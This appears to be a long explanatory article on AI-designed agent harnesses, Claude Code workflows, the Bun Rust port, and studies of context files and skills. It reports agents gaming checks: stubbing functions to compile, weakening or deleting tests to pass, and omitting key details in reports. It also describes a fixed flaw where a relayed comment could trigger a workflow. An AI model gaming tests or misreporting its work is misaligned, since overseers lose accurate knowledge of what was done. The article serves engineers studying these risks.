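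Once the developer confirms the answers, the meta-agent writes the configuration and prompts and connects the tools. It then runs the new agent on sample tasks, reads the outputs and logs, and changes whatever seems to have caused the failures. It might rewrite a prompt or put a new wrapper around a tool. It repeats these tests and changes until the new agent meets its targets.

One of the meta-agent's improvements was a better error message for failed edits. Coding agents often edit a file by quoting the text they want to replace, and the edit fails if the quotation is slightly wrong. The refined message shows the closest matching text and the difference. It also includes instructions to correct the quotation and not to use workarounds, such as creating a new file to override the old one. An engineer could have written this message, but only after noticing how agents behave when an edit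 fails.

Wong and colleagues tested the refined tools on 100 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of longer repository tasks. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the agent solved 51% of them, compared with 44% with simple editing and command-line tools. The comparison doesn't show how the meta-agent compares with a good engineer, because nobody tuned the simple tools by hand for the experiment.

With the same model, Confucius solved 52.7% of all 731 public tasks, compared with 43.6% for SWE-Agent, an academic harness. With GPT-5.2, it solved 59.0%, three percentage points more than OpenAI reported for its own harness. Only part of the lead comes from the meta-agent's refinements, because the results also reflect the rest of the system, including its memory and its method of compressing long conversations.

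### Do the gains carry over to new tasks?

As with prompts, the winning agent's score on the tasks used in the search tends to overestimate how well it will do on other tasks. Code can also be fitted to a particular benchmark in more ways than a prompt can. For example, a harness can include a rule that helps only when a certain word appears in the task.

Meta-Harness's best-known result is open to the objection that the search and the final evaluation used the same 89 TerminalBench-2 tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, its harness solved 76.4% of them, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, a difference of about one and a half tasks. Lee and colleagues defend reusing the tasks on the grounds that the benchmark is small and expensive, and they checked the code for text copied from specific tasks.

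Their other experiments are stronger evidence. On nine text-classification datasets not used in the search, the harness averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for ACE. In mathematics, they searched for a better way to look up solved examples and tested it on 200 new olympiad-level problems with five models, four of which were not used in the search. The resulting method raised the average score by 4.7 points over no lookup, but by only 1.3 points over a standard keyword search.

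Broader comparisons have found less transfer. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) examines three search methods and 11 models, and splits each gain into overfitting, extra computation per task, and a remainder that may be general improvement. In the 21 settings where scores on the search tasks clearly rose, overfitting explained 54% of the gain on average and extra computation 14%. That leaves at most 32% for general improvement, or about 3 points of a typical 10-point gain. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) likewise argues for comparing these searches with methods that only spend more computation on each task, which an engineer can do without redesigning the agent, for example by letting it try three times.

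*RRSI* (2026) compares several methods for improving an agent harness, using three agent benchmarks that were not part of the search. The starting harness averaged 39.7. Meta-Harness added 0.9 points, and two other methods scored below the starting harness. The paper's own method reached 43.6, although it gained the least on the search tasks. It shrinks the permitted size of edits over time and has a model reject rules that are specific to one task. The developers of the winning method ran the comparison themselves, but the ranking makes sense because such restrictions should reduce overfitting.

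*AutoSaddler* (2026) reports larger gains on held-out tasks from GAIA2, a benchmark for general assistants. Its harness solved 62.0% of them, compared with 54.6% for the better of GEPA and Meta-Harness. A second, independent search reached 58.6%, so the result depends partly on luck. A search on a different set of simulated data gained 5.9 points over the starting harness.

Xu's results suggest that fixing a fault in a harness can improve scores on new benchmarks. On five benchmarks not used in the search for a better harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's evolved harness scored an average of 12.5 points above the starting one. Nearly all of this gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, where agents search a large collection of documents and the score rose from 34 to 90. The starting harness passed every search result to the model in full, and some were too long for the model to accept, so the evolved harness shortened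 them. The average gain on the other four benchmarks was 1.6 points, which could be due to chance.

Shah and Kathrotia found something similar with code repositories. Their 142-line starting harness solved 2 of 40 held-out bug reports, 20 of which came from a repository that the search had not used. A harness that the system improved one part at a time, with a test after each change, solved 16. An unrestricted rewrite solved 17 but used almost ten times as many tokens per task. When they moved both harnesses to a stronger model, the version improved in steps solved 15 and the rewrite solved 12. With only 40 tasks, these differences are too small to rank the two harnesses by accuracy, but the difference in token use is clear.

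The largest gains in these experiments came when the starting harness lacked basic features, such as shortening long outputs. A mature harness usually has these features already. Xu's evolved harnesses for the two stronger models did about as well as Codex and Claude Code, which engineers built. A team that uses a commercial coding agent would therefore probably gain much less than the headline figures suggest, unless its tasks are unusual.

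### When a new design pays for itself

A search costs money before the new agent does any useful work. El and colleagues model the total cost of n runs as

C₀ + n·c,

where C₀ is the fixed cost of the design and c is the cost of each run. C₀ includes both the meta-agent's work and the trial runs of every candidate, including the rejected ones.

Suppose, for illustration, that a search costs $200 and finds an agent that is as accurate as the old one but $0.02 cheaper per run. The search pays for itself after 200 / 0.02 = 10,000 runs. If the nightly job starts one subagent for each of 30 failed tests, this takes 333 nights, or about eleven months. A search that cost $44, as AFlow's did, would pay for itself after 2,200 runs at the same saving.

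If the new agent is also more accurate, the sensible comparison is cost per correct answer. Let a be the share of answers that are correct. The two agents are then equally good value when

n = C₀ / (c_old · a_new / a_old − c_new).

For example, suppose the old agent costs $0.10 per run and is right 60% of the time, while the new one costs $0.11 and is right 72% of the time. The old agent would cost $0.12 to produce as many correct answers as the new one averages per run, so the same $200 design now breaks even after 200 / (0.12 − 0.11) = 20,000 runs. If the new agent cost $0.12 or more per run, it would never break even.

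In El and colleagues' experiments, the AI-designed agents usually made more model calls than the hand-designed ones and cost more per question. On two of the four benchmarks, the best design broke even after about 15,000 questions, and only when the meta-agent ignored its earlier discoveries. On the other two, no design broke even, however many questions it answered. The prices and models date from the GPT-3.5 period, so the method of calculation is more useful now than the figure of 15,000.

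A search can make up for the tokens it uses much sooner if the starting harness is wasteful. Shah and Kathrotia's improved harness cut average use per task from 114,800 tokens to 46,700, and the savings offset the 100 trial runs in fewer than 100 tasks.

The model leaves out the cost of people's time. If the engineer spends four hours collecting and labeling old failures, at $100 an hour, the fixed cost in the first example rises from $200 to $600 and the break-even point from 10,000 runs to 30,000. The model also assumes that a wrong answer costs no more than the run that produced it. This is reasonable when a test can reject wrong answers automatically, and El and colleagues recommend the model mainly for such cases. In the nightly job, one real bug mislabeled "flaky" could cost more than the whole search.

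### What people still decide

| System | Decisions that stay with people | Decisions the AI system makes |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Design of Agentic Systems | Tasks, scoring and the basic functions available | The structure and code of each new agent |
| AFlow | Tasks, scoring, the template and the number of rounds | The steps and prompts in the workflow |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Tasks, scoring, and the rules for keeping agents and choosing which to modify | Changes to the agent's own code |
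| Meta-Harness | Search tasks, scoring, starting harnesses and the files it may change | Which records to read and how to change the harness |
| Self-Harness | Tasks, scoring, editable parts and the acceptance rule | Which failures to address and how |
| Confucius | The agent's purpose, limits, tools and tests | The configuration, the prompts and later repairs |

In Meta-Harness, people also write the meta-agent's instructions. Lee and colleagues found that improving these instructions helped more than running longer searches, and they recommend running a few short trial searches just to correct the instructions. They also suggest choosing tasks that the starting harness finds hard, because tasks the agent already solves give the search little information.

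The scoring program has to stay where the agent can't edit it, because some self-improving agents have raised their scores by weakening the tests. Xu recommends keeping other safeguards outside the harness too, and having people review the evolved code before use.

None of the six loops waits for a person to approve each change, so human review usually comes at the end. Meta-Harness produces programs of roughly 100 to 1,000 lines, which an engineer can read in an afternoon. The engineer would probably notice a list of memorised answers, but could easily miss a line like the one that limited Luna's history to 48,000 characters, because it looks like an ordinary setting.

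## How does an AI system compose a workflow and connect tools?

A meta-agent tests many designs before an engineer receives the best one. In everyday work, a coding agent usually plans the steps once, for the current task, and may start them within minutes. It divides the work among subagents, writes their prompts and decides how results pass between steps. It may also write or repair the subagents' tools.

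### What a lead agent has to tell a subagent

A subagent works in its own context window and usually hasn't seen the conversation in which the engineer explained what she wanted. The *lead agent*, which starts the subagent, therefore has to put everything relevant into the subagent's prompt. In June 2025, Anthropic described how it learned to do this while building a web research system. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Anthropic: How we built our multi-agent research system*, quotes the main rule, which is that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries.

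In the nightly job, "look into the login failure" would be a poor prompt. A better one would ask the subagent to decide whether a bug, a flaky test or an outage caused the failure, and to return one label with the log line that supports it. It would also name the log-search tool and the test's source file, forbid edits, and set a limit of ten tool calls. Course slides from UT Austin list such a limit as one of the boundaries. Without boundaries, if five tests failed because of the same database outage, all five subagents might investigate the database.

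Anthropic's early lead agents made mistakes of this kind. Some gave instructions as vague as "research the semiconductor shortage", and their subagents duplicated one another's work. Others started 50 subagents for a simple question or searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist. Anthropic corrected these mistakes mainly by rewriting prompts, and the lead agent's instructions now suggest starting about three subagents at once.

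On Anthropic's internal test, Claude Opus 4 leading a group of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. Part of the gain may come from using more tokens, since multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many as a chat and single agents used 4 times as many. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* describes multi-agent systems as less effective for tightly interdependent tasks such as coding. Thirty test logs are easy to divide among subagents because each log can be read without knowing what is in the others, but a bug that spans several files is harder to divide because one subagent's change can invalidate another's.

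### Moving the plan into a program

A lead agent that plans turn by turn reads every result before it chooses the next step. After 30 test logs, its context window holds 30 reports, and it may treat the last test differently from the first. A fixed workflow avoids this but can't adapt as freely. InfoQ's *The Self-Building Agent* describes an experiment where a code assistant designed a coding system in both styles. One design was more flexible and the other was faster.

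The nightly job uses one of Claude Code's dynamic workflows, which Anthropic launched in May 2026. The runtime that executes Claude's script keeps the subagents' answers in the script's variables, and only the final answer enters Claude's context window. In simplified form, a better script for the job could look like this:

```
failed = agent("List the tests that failed last night.")

labels = for each test in failed, in parallel:
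    first = agent("Read the log for {test}. Label the failure BUG,
                   FLAKY or OUTAGE, and quote the line that shows why.")
    check = agent("Another agent gave {test} this label: {first}.
                   Look for evidence that the label is wrong.")
    if check found a problem, use UNSURE
    otherwise, use first

unlabeled = tests in failed that have no label
return labels and unlabeled
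```

For each `agent(...)` call, the runtime fills in the parts of the quoted prompt that are in braces, then starts one subagent with that prompt. The loop runs the same two steps for every test. The second subagent receives the label and the quoted line but not the reasoning behind them, so it has to examine the log itself. The first version of the nightly script silently dropped any test whose subagent stalled, and the `unlabeled` line fixes this.

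The script can't read files or run commands, so the subagents do that work. It also can't check the time or generate random numbers because, as Anthropic explains, an interrupted run has to make the same calls in the same order when Claude relaunches it. The runtime can then reuse the results of finished subagents, up to the first one that failed or whose prompt has changed. It reruns everything after that point.

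When a subagent stops producing output, the runtime restarts it from the same prompt, up to five times. The new attempt has no record of the previous one, but any changes the previous attempt made to files remain. This is harmless when the subagents only read logs, but in a workflow that edits code, the new attempt may begin with a half-finished edit.

The script above needs one subagent to list the failures and two for each failing test, so 30 failures take 61 subagents. By default, at most 16 run at a time. A night with 500 failures would need 1,001 subagents, but the runtime allows only 1,000 in a single run. Claude Code shows a warning when a workflow schedules more than 25 agents or is likely to use more than 1.5 million tokens. The warning doesn't pause the run, and nobody is there to see it when the workflow runs at 2 a.m.

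### What the engineer sees before launch

Claude Code's approval request would list the same phases whether or not the script included the line that reports unlabeled tests, so the engineer should open the script at least once before she approves it.

Whether she gets this request depends on the permission mode, the setting that determines which actions need a person's consent.

| Permission mode | When Claude Code asks before starting a workflow |
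|---|---|
| Manual, or accepting file edits automatically | Every time, unless she has told it to stop asking about that workflow in that project |
| Auto, where a classifier reviews actions | Only the first time, or never if the ultracode setting is on |
| Bypass permissions | Never |
| Non-interactive runs and programs built on Claude Code's Agent SDK | Never, though permission rules can still block the launch |

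*Ultracode* is a setting that lets Claude decide when a task warrants a workflow. One request can then lead to several workflows in a row, such as one to understand the code, one to change it and one to verify the change. The setting also turns off the warning about large runs.

In auto mode, one approval also covers later launches, including launches of scripts that Claude hasn't written yet. Anthropic recommends this mode for workflows in its launch announcement, so an engineer who follows the advice may approve one plan and never see another request. In manual mode, a script that Claude has just written for the current task always needs approval. The option to stop asking appears only when the engineer runs a saved or supplied workflow by name.

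Her permission rules still apply to the subagents' actions, and Anthropic notes that a rule forbidding an action applies in every mode. But she can't give the workflow new instructions once it starts. To inspect the labels before agents begin repairing bugs, she has to run the sorting and the repairs as separate workflows. She can watch and stop a run from a progress view, which shows each subagent's prompt, recent tool calls and result.

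A user can also request a workflow in Claude Code by typing the word "ultracode" in a prompt. Before version 2.1.210, a workflow could start without the user's request if the word appeared in a comment on a proposed code change and another program relayed that comment into the conversation. Claude Code now accepts the word only when a person types it.

### How 50 workflows translated Bun

Anthropic's main example of a large workflow is the translation of Bun, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Programmers must manage memory themselves in Zig, and many of Bun's bugs came from freeing memory too early, twice or not at all. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes. Anthropic reported that Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used workflows to produce roughly 750,000 lines of Rust in eleven days, with 99.8% of the existing tests passing.

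*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives a fuller account. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he is not a neutral source, but he describes the failures in detail. He first spent three hours discussing with Claude how to express common Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. A workflow then produced a second document on how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Sumner read both documents himself and tried the translation on three files before running it on all 1,448.

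For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for errors and a fourth applied the corrections. The first full run went wrong within about two minutes because the agents shared a copy of the repository, and some ran commands that set aside or discarded changes others were still making. Sumner had Claude ban those commands in the workflow. He then divided the work among four copies of the repository, with 16 agents in each.

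Later, the agents got code to compile by replacing functions with empty stand-ins, and wrote long comments to defend other workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the behavior stopped within a few hours. In both cases he corrected the instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. A correction to a workflow applies to every remaining file, which matters when agents are writing up to 1,300 lines a minute.

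The port used about 50 workflows and cost around $165,000 at list prices, or $15,000 a day. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

### What Bun's tests missed

Sumner reports that every test passed on every platform before he merged the new code on 14 May 2026, and that nobody had skipped or deleted any. On Linux, 60,624 tests passed. Neither account explains why Anthropic's figure is slightly lower. But by July, users and developers had found 19 regressions, meaning things that worked in the old version and failed in the new one, all of which the team has fixed.

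One regression came from a line that looks almost the same in Zig and Rust. The Zig code checked a condition and, as part of the check, added a file to a list. Rust kept this kind of check in the developers' test builds, which worked, but removed it from the version that users receive. That version therefore stopped adding the file, and live page updates broke in some projects.

Another came from a temporary value that an agent had left in the code, with a comment saying it was a stand-in. It cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that some real projects exceeded. Both faults were visible in the code, but neither the reviewing agents nor the tests caught them.

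A test pass rate covers only the behavior that somebody thought to test. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026), who created Zig, asks how a test suite that missed so many bugs in the old code can be enough to validate a million unreviewed lines of new code. The regressions show that the suite wasn't enough on its own. But Kelley overstates when he calls the code unreviewed, because two agents reviewed each file and Sumner compared many passages side by side. A translation is also easier to check than a new feature, since the old program shows what the new one should do.

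Evidence from use of the Rust version is fairly good. Claude Code has run on it since June, and Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy. Prisma, a company that hosts applications, tested the Rust version against the memory leaks and lost database connections that had affected the old version. Sumner quotes a Prisma engineer as saying the new version handled them perfectly.

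The eleven days cover only the work up to the merge. In the following weeks, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and fed 100 billion generated inputs to Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files, which led to about 15 proposed fixes. *Bun 1.4* (Sumner, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the first stable Rust release on 20 August, fourteen weeks after the merge, though the team also added many features in that time.

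Few teams could repeat this without preparation. Gergely Orosz, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, lists a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite and a willingness to spend a lot on tokens. Bun's tests are in TypeScript rather than Zig, so the same tests could run on both the original and the Rust version.

### Loops that find their own work

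Sumner started his workflows and watched them for most of the eleven days. Some engineers now set up *loops*, which start on a schedule, look for work, hand it to agents and record what the agents did. Addy Osmani's *Loop Engineering* (2026) identifies five parts of a loop, plus a stored record of progress. The last column of the table applies them to the nightly job.

| Part | What it does | In the nightly job |
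|---|---|---|
| Automation | Starts runs on a schedule and looks for work | The timer starts the job at two |
| Separate working copies | Keep parallel agents from overwriting each other's changes | Each repair has its own copy of the code |
| Skills | Hold project knowledge that an agent would otherwise guess | The rule for calling a test flaky |
| Connectors | Link agents to the team's other tools | Access to the test server and issue tracker |
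| Subagents | Let one agent propose a change and another check it | One repairs a bug and another reviews the repair |
| Stored record | Tells later runs what is done and what is next | A file listing the bugs already repaired |

The engineer's original job only sorted failures, so it needed no separate copies and kept no record. If she extends it to repair bugs, it will need a record. Otherwise, Tuesday's run could start again on a bug that Monday's run had repaired, because nobody had merged the repair. Osmani notes that both Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, now supply all the parts, which engineers previously had to build and maintain themselves.

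Claude Code has two commands for repeating work. `/loop` reruns a prompt at set intervals. `/goal` keeps an agent working until a condition is true, such as all the tests in one folder passing. After every turn, a second, smaller model checks whether the condition is met, so the agent that wrote the code doesn't decide when the work is finished.

The second model guards against an agent that stops too early, but it can only apply the condition the engineer wrote. If she asks for all the payments tests to pass, the agent could meet the goal by deleting the failing ones, so she would have to add that the tests must stay as they are. Prompt optimisers have the same weakness when their scoring rule omits a requirement.

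Codex sends runs that find something to an inbox and archives the rest, so the engineer doesn't have to read dozens of empty reports. But the archive also collects runs that missed a bug, so she should open an archived run now and then. Osmani describes himself as sceptical and warns that token costs can vary wildly, but he offers no measurements of how well loops perform.

### How agents write and repair tools

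A model chooses a tool by reading its name and description, so a misleading description can do as much harm as a bad instruction. For its research system, Anthropic built an agent that tests tools. When given a flawed MCP tool, the agent tried it dozens of times, noted what went wrong and rewrote the description to help other agents avoid the same failures. According to the account Willison quotes, later agents using the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time. Because these tools had known flaws, a team whose descriptions are already good should expect a smaller improvement.

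Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* (2025) sets out a broader method. Suppose the engineer wants a tool for reading test logs:

1. Claude Code writes a first version, and she tries it herself.
2. Claude Code generates dozens of realistic tasks, each with an answer that a program or a model can check.
3. An evaluation program gives each task to an agent and records its accuracy, time, tool calls, token use and errors.
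4. Claude Code reads the records and revises the tools and their descriptions.
5. The engineer tests the revised tools on held-out tasks.

The tasks should be hard enough to expose problems. Anthropic's example of a weak task is to search the payment logs for a given event and customer number, which practically specifies the tool call. A stronger task is to find the relevant log entries for a customer who was charged three times for one purchase, and to determine whether the problem affected anyone else. The checker shouldn't reject a correct answer over punctuation.

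Anthropic applied the method to its internal tools for Slack, a messaging service, and Asana, a task tracker. On held-out tasks, the versions Claude had optimised performed better than those Anthropic's researchers had written by hand. The result is encouraging, but Anthropic was testing its own model on its own tools.

The revisions are often simple. A tool that returns a whole log fills the context window, so a better one searches the log and returns the relevant lines with some surrounding text. Names work better than long random identifiers. In one example, an option for shorter answers cut a tool's response from 206 tokens to 72. Anthropic also noticed that Claude kept adding "2025" to web searches, which skewed the results, and fixed this by changing the tool's description.

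Anthropic recommends reading the raw records as well as the agents' comments on the tools, because agents may leave out what matters most. The engineer should also check what a shorter tool response leaves out. If her log-search tool returns only lines containing "error", it will omit the ordinary-looking lines that show two operations changing the same data, and the subagent will label the test flaky no matter how good its instructions are.

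### Combining repeated calls into one tool

Agents often make the same few tool calls at the start of every task, and the model has to run again between calls to choose the next one. *Optimizing Agentic Workflows using Meta-tools* (Abuzakuk, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2026) presents AWO, a method that finds such sequences in the records of past runs and combines each one into a *meta-tool*, a fixed program that makes all the calls at once.

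AWO first draws the runs as a branching diagram in which each branch is a tool call, with a count of the runs that made it. Experts write rules for merging branches that amount to the same thing, such as reading two files in a different order. AWO then starts from a common call and adds the next one only if more than half of the runs at that point make it. In symbols, it extends the sequence from point y to point z when

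w(y, z) > ½ · Σ w(y, y′),

where w is the number of runs that take a branch and the sum covers every branch leaving y.

Suppose 100 subagents in the nightly job begin by looking up the build, the version of the program that the test server ran. Next, 80 of them fetch the log and 20 open the test's source code. Since 80 is more than half of 100, AWO adds fetching the log to the sequence. Of those 80, 30 then search for a timeout, 28 search for an error and 22 rerun the test. None of these groups reaches 40, half of 80, so the sequence ends. The new tool looks up the build and fetches its log in one call, which saves 80 subagents a step. The other 20 can still use the original tools.

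Abuzakuk and colleagues tested AWO with GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AppWorld and on VisualWebArena, a set of 910 tasks on simulated websites. AWO reduced model calls by 5.6% to 11.9% and cost by 4.2% to 15%. The success rate rose by up to 4.2 percentage points but fell slightly for Claude on AppWorld, a drop the researchers attribute to chance.

All five meta-tools for AppWorld only logged the agent in to an application. Agents used them in 98.2% of tasks, because almost every task begins with a login. On VisualWebArena, where tasks diverge sooner, agents used the meta-tools in 30.6% of tasks with GPT-5.1 and 16.3% with Claude. Abuzakuk and colleagues took the AppWorld sequences from the same benchmark they used to measure the savings, so a team whose tasks change from month to month may save less.

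A meta-tool is ordinary code, so an engineer can test it like any other function. But because it combines several calls into one, the agent no longer examines the results in between. If the build lookup returns the previous night's build, a subagent working step by step might notice the wrong date before fetching the log. The meta-tool will fetch the wrong log unless someone has written a date check.

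## Do AI-written instruction files and skills help?

To find out whether a context file helps agents do better work, someone has to run them on the same tasks with and without it, because an engineer can't tell just from reading the file. Several research teams ran such comparisons in 2026, some for context files and some for skills.

### Context files and task success

Gloaguen and colleagues tested agents on two sets of tasks: SWE-bench Lite, with 300 tasks from popular Python repositories that have no context file, and a new set of 138 tasks from less popular repositories whose developers had added one. Each agent attempted every task once without a context file and once with a file generated by its own built-in command. It also attempted each new task once with the developers' file. A task counted as solved if the agent's change passed all the tests.

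The four agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 Mini, and Qwen Code with an open model. Their average results were:

| Context file | Solved, SWE-bench Lite | Solved, new tasks | Extra cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 59.6% | – |
| AI-written | 48.3% | 57.8% | 20% on SWE-bench Lite, 23% on new tasks |
| Developers' | – | 62.0% | 19% on new tasks |

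The AI-written files made no detectable difference to success. The developers' files did slightly better than no file, but a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in five if they had no effect. Their lead of about 4 points over the AI-written files is statistically significant (p = 0.038), but would not be after a strict correction for the study's four comparisons. The increase in cost is much more certain. On the new tasks, Claude Code solved 73% with no file, 70% with the developers' file and 65% with its own.

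### Why the files cost more without helping

The context files changed how the agents worked. When a file mentioned uv, a program for managing Python packages, agents ran it 1.6 times per task on average, and almost never otherwise. With a context file, agents also ran more tests, searched more and read more files, and GPT-5.2 used 22% more reasoning tokens on SWE-bench Lite. The extra work costs money, but it seldom changed whether the final code was right.

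Most of the AI-written files include an overview of the repository, but these overviews did not meaningfully help agents find the right code sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues measured this by counting the steps before an agent first touched a file that the developers' own fix had changed. GPT-5.1 Mini took longer with a context file because it searched for the file and read it again, sometimes repeatedly, although the harness had already loaded it.

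This is probably because an AI-written file mostly repeats what an agent can read elsewhere in the repository. To test this, the researchers deleted all other documentation and ran three of the four agents again. The AI-written files then raised success by 2.7 points on average and did better than the developers' files. So engineers with poorly documented projects may be right when they report that such a file helped.

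The experiment has limits that matter to a team deciding whether to keep its context file. All the repositories use Python, which models handle well. The tests also don't measure whether the code follows the team's conventions, which is a common reason for writing such a file. Since agents follow the instructions, a rule such as "never edit the generated files by hand" may be worth including even if it doesn't help them solve more tasks.

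### Which instructions to include and how to supply them

Gloaguen and colleagues also removed one kind of section at a time from the AI-written files and reran GPT-5.2. Removing the section on testing cut the cost per task by 21% on the new tasks and 16% on SWE-bench Lite, and did not significantly change success. Removing the overview or the section on tools did not significantly change success either.

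Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026), in *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, tested which kinds of instruction help an agent rebuild a software library. Agents wrote context files for five small Python libraries, using every combination of five instruction categories. A fresh agent then had to rebuild the library from the file alone. With GPT-5.4, about 13% of the rebuilt libraries passed all the original tests. The share was 16% for files that included steps for rebuilding the library, 7.5% for those with an overview and 6% for those with implementation details. Files with more categories did no better.

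These differences are small (16% is 13 of 80 libraries and 6% is 5), and each combination had only one run. The result for overviews is still interesting because the file was the agent's only source of information here, so it couldn't repeat information from elsewhere.

How an agent receives the information may also matter. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared giving agents no context, the developers' file in the prompt, and a set of topic pages they could look up. Claude Code succeeded in 53%, 56% and 56% of its attempts, respectively, and Codex in 59%, 57% and 53%. With only 15 tasks for one agent and 17 for the other, the experiment would miss even a 30-point effect more than 40% of the time. The topic pages were also much longer than the context file in two of the three repositories. The experiment alone rules out little, but its results agree with those of the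 larger study, and it used newer models.

Khatri's reading of the near misses is more informative than the averages. In one task, the agent had to renew a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that retried after a failure. A description of the repository would not have corrected this design mistake.

Khatri also found one kind of instruction that seemed to save work. The context file of opshin, a compiler, warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, which an agent would otherwise learn by running it. Claude Code ran the whole suite 3.7 times per attempt without the warning, 2.4 times with the file in its prompt, and 1.7 times with the topic pages. Its average time fell from 45 minutes to 34. These results come from five tasks, and Codex showed no such change.

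A team can run the same comparison on its own file. It should choose tasks that its agent solves only some of the time, because a task the agent always solves or always fails can't show an effect. Of the 15 tasks that both of Khatri's agents attempted, six were in this middle range for one agent but not the other.

### Skills from people and skills from the agent itself

A skill can cover a specialised procedure in more detail than a context file. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this helps on 87 tasks in eight fields, including software engineering, finance and natural science. Each task comes with *curated* skills, which people selected and checked, and a program that marks the result as pass or fail. The task instructions never name a skill, so the agent has to notice a useful one and load it. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, the curated skills raised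 the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

The largest gains came when a skill supplied a method that agents didn't choose for themselves. In one task, agents had to use river flow records to identify stations at risk of flooding. Without a skill, they tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and they passed 1.9% of the time. With a curated skill that included the distribution the US Geological Survey uses for flood frequency and the function calls for it, they passed 68.5% of the time. The gain on software engineering tasks was smaller, at 11.6 points, probably because models already have more knowledge of that field.

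Skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points, often because the skill prescribed a more elaborate method than the task needed. The five tasks with the longest instructions gained 0.7 points on average, while the half with shorter instructions gained about 20. The tasks also differ in other ways, so length may not be the cause.

A team that installs an ordinary public skill should expect a smaller improvement than these averages, because Li and colleagues chose skills from the top quarter for quality and rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

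They then had three agents write their own skills. In the first session, an agent read the task and wrote one or more skills with the help of skill-creator, Anthropic's skill for writing skills. They instructed the agent in its prompt not to solve the task. In the second session, a fresh agent attempted the task with only those skills.

| Agent | No skill | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
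| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The self-written skills lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points, while the curated ones raised it by 18.2 to 24.8. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs that the researchers examined, the second agent never opened the skills. This explains why the skills didn't help, but unopened skills shouldn't lower the pass rate. Missing runs can account for at most 1 to 3 points of the drop.

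Part of the loss with Claude Code came from the experiment's setup, in which both sessions shared a workspace. In one task, the first session produced a correct 3D file but saved it in a temporary folder, because its instructions were not to solve the task. The run ended before the session finished writing the skill.

Other skills contained errors stated as fact. One specified millimetres for a scanned object's measurements, and the second agent followed it and reported a mass wrong by a factor of 1,000. The curated skill includes a warning against this assumption. The researchers later changed the test to accept the millimetre interpretation too, so the task may have been ambiguous.

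An earlier version of SkillsBench gave a milder result. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored 32.0% with self-written skills, 29.9% with none and 43.6% with curated ones, according to figures cited in *SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The self-written skills came from a single model call, without the two-session procedure. Both versions support the conclusion that untested self-written skills bring little or no benefit. The loss of 8 to 11 points is less certain, because it depends partly on how the agents had to write and find the skills.

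### Revising a skill after agents have tried it

SkillEvolver has agents use a skill before it is finished. Its procedure for each task has five steps:

1. An agent reads a training task and writes four different plans for solving it.
2. Four fresh agents each try one plan, and the task's tests mark the results.
3. The first agent compares the successful runs with the failed ones and writes a skill based on the differences.
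4. Another agent checks the skill for faults, such as file names copied from the training task.
5. Four more agents attempt the training task with the skill installed. The first agent corrects whatever misled them, and the check is repeated.

In a factory-scheduling task, the first version of the skill had instructions for each part of the job but didn't make clear which script to run first, and agents stalled at that point. The second version put the main script at the top, and the pass rate on the test task rose from 20% to 100%. The model that wrote the skill would have had trouble finding this fault by rereading, because it already had the missing information.

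*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the revising agent more freedom. The agent decides which failures to work on, how many new versions to write (up to four) and when to stop. A separate reviewer rejects any version that agents never load. Before working on the test skills, the agent practises on others and revises its own instructions for improving skills.

| Source of the skill | Zhang and colleagues: Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | Tao and colleagues: Codex, GPT-6 Luna |
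|---|---|---|
| No skill | 29.9% | 45.5% |
| Self-written, without testing | 32.0% | 42.9% |
| Skill-creator, adapted to run without people | 33.9% | 48.0% |
| SkillEvolver, steps 1 to 4 only | 48.2% | – |
| SkillEvolver, all steps | 56.9% | 54.5% |
| Skill∞ | – | 60.7% |
| Curated by people | 43.6% | 56.4% |

Both teams used the same 83 SkillsBench tasks, and each found that its own method beat the curated skills. But SkillEvolver scored slightly lower than the curated skills when Tao and colleagues ran it. Skill∞ also scored just below them, at 55.9%, when its agent used its original instructions.

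Since the newer agent starts from a higher score, it helps to compare how much of the remaining gap each kind of skill closes:

g = (score with skill − score without) / (100 − score without).

The curated skills closed about 20% of the gap in both experiments. SkillEvolver closed 39% in its developers' experiment and 17% in the rerun. Its advantage may depend on the model, or Tao and colleagues may not have used it as well as its developers did. Tao and colleagues' comparison is cleaner in one respect, because they ran every method themselves, while SkillEvolver's developers relied on published scores for some methods. Skill∞ also beat the curated skills with a different model (66.5% against 61.2%) and in a different harness (56.9% against 53.3%).

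### Does testing explain the improvement?

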